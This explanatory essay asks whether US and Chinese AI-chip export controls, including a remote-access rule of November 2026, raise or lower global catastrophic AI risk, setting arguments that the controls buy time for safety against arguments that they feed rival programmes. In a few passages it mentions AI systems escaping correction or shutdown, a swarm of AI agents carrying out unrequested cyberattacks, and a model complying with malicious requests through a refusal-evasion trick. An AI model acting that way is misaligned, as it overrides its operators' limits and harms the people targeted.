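# Do AI chip export controls that split the world's hardware supply raise or lower global AI risk?

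## What the chip controls restrict and how they divide AI hardware

Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a government licence to sell China the most advanced processors for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues and enforces the controls, and the Netherlands and Japan have imposed some of the same restrictions on their own chip-equipment makers. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and, since 2025, by limiting what its companies may buy from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI developers use. As a result, the world's supply of AI hardware is splitting. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe support the controls because slowing China might give more cautious developers time to make their systems safe. Others with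 the same worry expect the controls to cause harm by leading to uncoordinated rival programmes or by concentrating too much power in too few hands.

### Why AI needs special chips, and who makes them

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and making or using it mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or one from the Ascend series of the Chinese company Huawei, does many thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Compute, the amount of calculation available for AI, depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run.

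To train a model, a developer feeds it text or other data, measures the error in its output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Thousands of chips work together and continually exchange results, so training needs fast connections between chips as well as fast chips. Running the finished model takes far less calculation per answer, but the total grows with the number of users. Speed is often limited by how quickly the chip can fetch the parameters from memory, which it must do again for each fragment of text. The two uses have become harder to separate because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding the successes, and each attempt requires running the model. A shortage of chips therefore limits both which models a country's developers can build and how many copies they can run.

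Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs its processors but owns no factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its leading AI chips and those of most other leading designers. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can print some patterns just as fine by exposing one layer several times, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors this way. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest.

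Each of these steps is a chokepoint, because so few firms can perform it that whoever governs them can restrict everyone else. The United States does not directly govern TSMC or the Korean memory makers, but under the foreign direct product rule it claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This claim is broad because practically every advanced chip factory uses American software and machinery.

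### The rules in order

The first restriction came before any American rules on AI chips. A Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and from 2018 American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop the delivery. The Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019 and did not renew it, so China has had to make its advanced chips without EUV machines from ASML ever since.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the rules that began the present policy. They required a licence to send China chips above a performance threshold, items for Chinese supercomputers, or tools for Chinese factories that make more advanced processors and memory chips. American citizens and residents also needed permission to help such factories. By default, BIS would refuse licences for tools going to Chinese-owned ones. Reuters, in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, called the rules the biggest shift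 in decades in US policy on technology exports to China.

The chip threshold had a gap because a chip fell under the rule only if it exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's calculation speed, cut its connection speed to below the limit, and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800 was still useful for training AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test and set limits based on calculation speed and calculation speed per unit of chip area, so that sellers could not avoid the rule by offering smaller chips in larger numbers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*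 describes the package as covering both China's purchases and its own manufacturing. The companion rule on chipmaking tools was BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The package also covered countries in the Middle East and the foreign offices of Chinese companies. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its buying office is.

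In December 2024, the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. This affected Chinese chip designers as well as buyers of Nvidia's products, because Huawei's processors need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also placed the first controls on the parameters of closed AI models, meaning models whose parameters are kept secret by their developers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but days before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and did not replace it for a year and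 a half.

The Trump administration's policy on direct sales to China changed direction twice within a year. After October 2023, Nvidia had designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It had far less computing power than the H100 but fast memory, so it was poor for training models and rather good for running them. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best and about six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate in The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. Nvidia must apply for licences, which officials consider case by case; China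 may receive no more than half the volume that American customers buy; and the US government takes 25% of the proceeds, as Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* reported. By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House of Representatives committee released in November and Reuters reported.

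### The rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. This is called remote access, and it means using chips in another country over a network. Chinese demand led data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries to grow quickly. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites a think tank's estimate that remote access supplied about 24% of China's AI compute.

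BIS moved against it on 16 November 2026 by filing a new rule for public inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Publication was scheduled for 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took place that day. Press accounts differ on the effective date; ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately.

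The rule has four main parts. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such compute have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China; American-owned buyers are exempt if the required reports are made. Factories that make or package chips for designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to show that a design falls outside the controls. Finally, BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement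 for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

The threshold for "significant volume" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is close to the 750 chips that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", which is consistent if VOA was counting the newer Blackwell generation, rated at a little over twice as many units per chip. The limit is well under half of what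 DeepSeek used for V3. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several connected sites. Compute used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users does not count.

How much of this is new law is in dispute. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule, which covered chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years. Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers in good faith may have to answer for it. The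 agency itself was perhaps not of one mind, since its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is what the US government has called AI in its regulations since an executive order of 2026.)

The rules were still changing in early December 2026. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reported that three Republican committee chairmen had asked on 12 November for the annual defence act to include four bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Proposals before Congress would let it review chip licences, require chips to be tracked, press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools, and put the remote-access restriction into statute.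 In *No Red Flags*, an analysts' newsletter of 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expected more legislation to follow.

### China's own restrictions

The Chinese government has also helped divide the market. From about August 2025 it in effect blocked purchases of Nvidia's H20, just after Washington had allowed them again, and Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. In January 2026, the same week that the US formally approved the H200, Chinese customs told its agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The Business Times reported that those companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in inventory. The officials gave no reasons, but guesses included protecting domestic chipmakers and gaining leverage in trade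 talks.

The block loosened in July. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training compute and thought China's goal was still self-sufficiency, the ability to make the AI chips it needs without foreign chips, tools or memory. The first deliveries arrived in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland.

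Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips by May, so a Chinese ceiling of under 200,000 suggests that Beijing was stricter than Washington on this class of chip in mid-2026. The comparison is rough because approved chips have not necessarily been delivered and the American figure includes AMD chips. American rules still set the limit for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow China to have at all. China has also objected to the November rule, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

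### What the controls are officially for

The declared purpose of the controls has always been military and strategic advantage. In the October 2023 rule on chipmaking tools, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited China's military modernisation and its capacity to violate human rights. In the November 2026 rule, BIS lists the dangers it sees in models that a hostile state trains or runs on American chips, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Diffusion Rule came somewhat closer to AI safety concerns, since it offered chips to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures, but it too was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors. The Trump administration had a commercial and strategic argument for relaxing the limits on the H200. Asia Financial reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and others held that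 such sales discourage Chinese competitors.

Officials set the thresholds and granted the exceptions with national advantage in view, and they never declared reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe as an aim. The aims do overlap, because some of the dangers on BIS's list would be catastrophes. Still, any effect the controls have on global safety is largely incidental, and there is no reason to assume it is positive.

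### Three things called fragmentation

Writers on the subject use "fragmentation" for at least three different conditions, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of split is that different companies make the chips. Google and Amazon design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and few people would say that this divides the world. Another is that the chips need different software stacks, the sets of programs that let developers use a chip. Nvidia's stack is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, and moving a large training project from one to the other means rewriting and retuning a good deal of code. China has only partly moved to its own software. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target of 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA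 for training.

Divided political control matters most for global risk. Political control is a government's power to stop the supply of chips, send inspectors into the data centre or order the operator to shut it down, and it can change while the maker and software stay the same. An H200 in Shanghai is an American product running American software, but once it has arrived the US has little say over its use. The same chip in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant stays within reach of American regulators, and the tenant can train much the same model on it. Selling chips to China therefore keeps the software shared but gives up control of the hardware, while renting them out still supplies the compute and gives up less control. From here on, hardware fragmentation means the division of AI chip supply into separate systems that differ in maker, software and political control. A Chinese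 model trained on Huawei chips with Huawei software in a Chinese data centre belongs to such a system, but most of China's leading models do not yet fit that description.

### Four kinds of risk

"Global AI risk" here means the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from AI, which could happen in four ways. People could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and be unable to correct it or switch it off. Someone could misuse a system that works as designed, for instance to make a pathogen or attack power grids. States could go to war, either because one fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI or because both have handed military decisions to machines that react too fast for anyone to intervene. And a small group, whether a government, a company or a faction within either, could use AI to seize power that nobody else can take back.

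The same policy can lower the risk of misuse and raise the risk of a seizure of power. Suppose a government confined all advanced chips to three heavily guarded data centres under a single authority. A terrorist group would find it much harder to get the compute to train or run a dangerous model, but the officials in charge of the centres would control a capability that no court, rival firm or foreign state could match. Two people who agree on the facts could reasonably disagree about this policy if one most fears engineered plagues and the other most fears dictatorship.

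## The case that controls buy time for safety work

People who support the controls because they fear an AI catastrophe mostly argue that the controls buy time for safety work. Developers do not yet know how to make very capable AI systems reliably do what people intend, and they are less likely to find out if they have to hurry. Slowing China would let the leading developers hurry less. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued this since early 2025, most plainly in an interview that February with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

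### A lead that can be spent

Amodei argued that if the United States and China are level at every stage, both will rationally keep racing, because AI is worth so much to each of them economically and militarily. American opponents of AI regulation often object that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, and Amodei told his interviewer that they are right. American developers therefore need a lead before they can be careful. They can gain one by building faster, but that uses up the time they would need for care. Or the government can hold China back, which takes none of their time. Amodei expected the United States to need some of both, and he favoured export controls because they ease the trade-off between speed and care.

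Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead, meaning that the best American models come two years before Chinese models of equal capability. He suggested that American developers could then spend six months making sure their own systems were safe and still be ahead. That would leave them a lead of 18 months. The delay has to be shorter than the lead for the leader to stay in front. With a seven-month lead, the same six-month delay would leave one month, and since nobody can measure the lead to the nearest month, a cautious government would keep the delay well under six months. Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping, since a developer that works at half speed for a year loses six months.

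The controls should get credit only for the part of the American lead that they create. If American developers would have been ten months ahead anyway and the controls raise that to 24, the controls have added 14. Those extra months delay the first dangerous system only if American developers use them to slow down. If they carry on at full speed, the first dangerous system arrives when it would have without the controls, and only the second, Chinese system arrives later.

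Amodei did not think an agreement with China could do the same. He pointed out that one law can bind all the American companies, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer and would gladly accept that, but he expected the two governments to stop only if someone produced overwhelming evidence of a danger to civilisation. He considered a lead of two years the most that was feasible, and keeping even that would mean protecting American models from Chinese state spies. Because the lead would run out, he wanted the United States to negotiate lasting international rules while it was still the stronger party, though he acknowledged that the whole plan might be futile.

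The timing of the lead matters as much as its size. Amodei granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he considered its eventual self-sufficiency almost irrelevant because he expected the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

### How Amodei's case has changed

Shortly before that interview, at the end of January 2025, Amodei had argued for the controls while barely mentioning safety. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasons step by step, and its low cost seemed to weaken the case for restricting chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because developers spend the savings on better models. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected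 American companies to have the chips, but thought China could smuggle tens of thousands and hardly a million, so well-enforced controls would determine whether China also had such AI.

In that essay, Amodei worried about Chinese military dominance. He also suggested that a temporary American lead might become a durable one, because AI systems can help to build better ones. That hope is hard to reconcile with the interview, because a country makes its lead last by moving as fast as it can, and it cannot use the same months for caution. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that Amodei has shown how a small advantage in models turns into military domination.

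In January 2026, as the Trump administration was opening sales of the H200, Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. The critical period would very likely fall within those years, so he saw no reason to help China now. He told Axios that cutting off the supply chain "gives us the time and the buffer" to deal with the dangers, as carried by Finviz. At Davos that month, he also said that American developers could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). The controls were by then more than three years old, and one of their firmest supporters did not think they had given developers enough time to slow down. Amodei blamed the recent loosening, but the same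 thing would happen if developers never felt their lead was large enough to let them slow down.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the company's case by describing two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies use that time to write rules. In the other, Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation). Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to use its chips efficiently.

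By this point Anthropic wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips as well as buying them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had been less concerned about renting, because the United States can cut off a renter's access at once, while chips in China can train one model after another. He still expected that large-scale renting would eventually have to stop. Distillation is harder to stop with chip rules. In a July 2026 letter, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that distillation lets China build much better models than its stock of chips would normally allow.

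In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September 2026 that AI developers slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

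A year or two is much longer than the six months in his earlier example. If only American developers delayed critical capability by two years, they would use up the largest lead that Amodei had thought possible. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, which might not cover even a one-year delay. The September plan therefore needs something besides the controls, and its last step is to attempt coordination with China. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in principle, but only if the controls delay China by more than a month for every month that American developers give up. According to Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would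 be a China that chose not to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

### What the time is for

Supporters of the controls have at least three different benefits in mind, and these do not all depend on the same facts.

One use of the lead is to give alignment researchers more time. The most capable models would improve slowly enough for testing and safety methods to keep up. This use requires the greatest sacrifice because American developers have to hold back their own progress.

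Controls could also buy time for regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts chip controls among the measures that keep options open until lawmakers are ready to act. He proposes that independent examiners test the most powerful models and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones. A comfortable lead would help pass such a law because it would weaken the objection that China will overtake the United States.

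Writers outside Anthropic have also made this part of the case. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at about ten times China's, with the gap growing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement, because Chinese developers depend on American ones. They distil American models and copy methods that American developers have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the lead might hardly change. The condition that s be smaller than L would then be too strict for release delays. A limit on American developers' compute would shrink the lead. But each step up in capability takes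 several times more compute than the last, so even a large cut in compute could shrink the lead less than one might expect, especially while China is short of chips.

The remaining benefit is that fewer developers work near the frontier, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Suppose six developers can build dangerous systems and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. With five developers, it is 9.6%. If the sixth is careless and has a 6% chance, keeping it out lowers the total from 15.0% to 9.6%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the benefit depends on whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones.

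Anthropic's 2028 paper offers some evidence that they are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. All of this is evidence about misuse. It is much weaker evidence on whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a system, and the agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei were American.

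Keeping a developer away from the frontier also works only temporarily. If China reaches the same capability two years later, the danger returns unless the leading developers have used that time to build defences or find safety methods that others will adopt. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic has commercial reasons to want Chinese developers held back. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes one such competitor, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as ranking above most of what Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American companies offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that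 Anthropic was leading the AI market and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

Anthropic's China policy has also cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that no other frontier developer had gone as far. Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* to Anthropic's commitment to racing and to Amodei's adversarial way of talking about China, but agrees with him about export controls. Anthropic's commercial interest is still a reason to look for independent evidence, especially on whether American developers are more careful,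 since Anthropic is one of the developers it is comparing.

### What has to be true

The argument rests on four factual claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Claim | What would count against it | Which benefits need it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls slow China | Chinese models trail American ones by no more than they would with free access to chips | All three |
| The critical period comes before China catches up in chips | Dangerous capabilities arrive only after China can make enough good chips of its own | All three |
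| The leader is more careful than its rival | American developers test, secure and release their models no more cautiously than Chinese ones | Mainly fewer developers; the others to a lesser degree |
| The leader uses the time | American developers keep going at full speed while ahead, and lawmakers pass no binding rules | Alignment research and regulation |

If the last claim is false, the controls could still help by keeping careless developers away from the frontier for a while. If the second claim is false, they could do harm even on Amodei's reasoning, because China would enter the critical period with a chip industry that the United States could no longer hold back.

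## The case that controls create rival, uncoordinated AI programmes

Some people fear an AI catastrophe as much as Amodei does but think the controls make one more likely. They believe the United States has pushed China towards a separate AI programme, with its own chips and fewer ties to anyone who could negotiate with it or warn it of dangers. "Uncoordinated" here means that the two programmes share no rules and that each learns late or never what the other has found out about the risks.

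A week after the first controls came out, the researcher Stephen Clare asked how they would affect existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* as poppinfresh (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who want to do as much good as possible discuss AI among other causes. He wondered whether the controls would eventually produce a powerful Chinese AI industry with no ties to the American one, but reached no conclusion. Commenters raised most of the objections that critics still make, and forum members have not settled the question. A later thread, *Longtermists are pushing a new Cold War with China*, describes a dilemma for a movement that wants both safe AI and peace between the great powers.

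### A signal to invest more

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, replied to Clare that the rules would clearly signal to China that Washington considered AI central to future military power and believed it was in an arms race. He thought there was hardly a better way to get China to put more money and talent into AI. Miller added that he was no China expert and had only taught online classes at a Chinese university, where many students already saw learning about AI as somewhat of a patriotic duty. This counts against his argument, because the students held that view before the October 2022 controls. The Chinese government had also published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and The Cipher Brief gives an industry estimate that it will spend well over $150 billion on semiconductors from 2014 to 2030. The controls did not create China's ambition, though they may have enlarged it or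 changed its aim.

It could matter a great deal if a government went from wanting AI for its factories and hospitals to trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public rhetoric or known investments that it was racing to AGI. If they were right in 2025, a country that raced because it thought its rival was racing could have started the race it feared.

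Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one of the countries.

| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

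With the first set of values, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whether the other country holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The two philosophers think a race between both countries is worse than its supporters admit, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. They also think that winning is worth less, because a small lead may not bring domination, and that cooperation has benefits of its own. With their values, a country does better by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing.

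Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 5p, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is the better choice when p is greater than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate. In any game with payoffs in this order, two governments that would both prefer not to race may still race because neither trusts the other enough. If the controls lower that trust, they can do harm even if neither government wants a race.

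*Against racing to AGI* does not discuss chip controls by name, but it says a racing country has two priorities, to slow down its competitors and to avoid slowing down itself. A government that restricted its rival's chips and also held back its own developers would not be racing by this definition. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 combines these two measures. However, Chinese officials feel the restriction at once, while they would have to take American restraint largely on trust.

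Critics differ on how much the controls are to blame for an arms race. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress proposed a government programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Larks (2024), *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported the proposal on the forum, and Karthik Tadepalli argued in the comments that export controls were enough to start an arms race. He said they signal hostility and force the two economies apart, so that each country has less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, did not go that far, but he had thought from the start, and still thought, that work on export controls was bad and likely to make an arms race worse. China's earlier investments count against Tadepalli's claim if he means that there would have been no race without the controls,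 but they are consistent with Habryka's, since a race that has already begun can still get worse.

Suspicion has grown on the American side too. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, observes that people in Washington are coming to see the competition more as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation, whether or not the beliefs behind this shift are well founded.

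### Selling chips on conditions

While Chinese developers depended on American chips, Washington could in principle have made safety a condition of sale, for instance by requiring buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. A commenter called aogara argued under Clare's post that if China relies less on American chips, the United States has less power to insist on safety standards. Aogara also expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years and thought this good, believing that China hardly cared about existential risk. Aogara was unsure which effect was larger, but thought that anyone who expected dangerous AI to be a long way off should care more about keeping influence. When another commenter asked for evidence that Beijing cared less than Washington, aogara conceded that this was uncertain.

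Two papers describe how conditional chip sales might work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty whose members would sell large quantities of leading chips only to states that comply with international safeguards, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty links access to nuclear technology with inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would have manufacturers put a tamper-resistant module in each chip, so that auditors could check how the chip was used wherever it ended up. Both plans require that few countries can make good chips, because otherwise buyers who dislike the conditions can buy elsewhere.

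Critics of export controls and some people who want a much stricter agreement both want few producers of advanced chips, but they disagree about whether the controls help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries and counts export controls among the means of preparing for a treaty. The critics think that China will build its own chip industry faster if it cannot buy chips abroad.

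The two parts of the controls probably have opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and their money and bug reports help it improve. A ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how many good chips Huawei can get made. Someone who cared only about keeping influence over Chinese developers might therefore keep the tool restrictions and sell or rent out chips under conditions. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by a supporter of the controls, suggests something close to this. It would stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad remote access to computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. The American rule of November 2026 took the opposite approach to remote access.

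Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, accepts part of the objection. He told The Cipher Brief that a technologically independent China "certainly poses a greater risk of strategic surprise". But he thinks it unrealistic to expect that the West could have kept China dependent indefinitely, given decades of Chinese industrial policy. Washington also had influence over a dependent China for years and did not use it for safety. Its terms for H200 exports concerned volume and revenue, and China's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that Beijing by then saw dependence as a danger in itself. An offer of chips in return for safety testing would probably have achieved more in 2021 than it would now.

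### What can cross between CUDA and CANN

Even when chip ecosystems are separate, a finished model made for one kind of chip can be used on another, although some software cannot.

A chip can carry out only simple instructions, such as fetching numbers, multiplying them and storing the result. AI developers rarely write these instructions themselves. They describe the model as a series of operations on tables of numbers, usually in a free program called PyTorch, and the software stack turns this description into instructions for a particular chip. Within the stack, a compiler does the translating, and libraries supply kernels, which are short programs that specialists have tuned to perform one operation as fast as the chip allows. Other software passes results between chips.

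Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN both do all of this. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and so many programmers use it that someone has usually met a given problem before. CANN is about a decade younger and has far fewer users. In August 2025 Huawei promised to publish its source code, hoping to attract more. The two companies' chips also differ in design, and a kernel written for one will not run on the other. Nvidia's processors keep thousands of small tasks going and switch between them while some wait for data. Huawei's Ascend chips have separate units for multiplying blocks of numbers and for simpler arithmetic, and the software has to plan the movement of data between them more closely.

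Moving a training project from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's takes several steps. Engineers use a Huawei adapter to replace PyTorch's standard operations with Ascend versions, and they rewrite any custom kernels. They may also have to change the number format. DeepSeek, for example, did much of V3's training in 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's H800 handled directly and Huawei's chips of the time did not. Engineers then divide the work among the chips again, because the memory and connections differ. They also compare trial runs on both systems, because tiny rounding differences can add up over many thousands of steps and spoil the training. DeepSeek's target for making this move with V5 is 2027, which partly reflects the difficulty of the work and partly the supply of chips.

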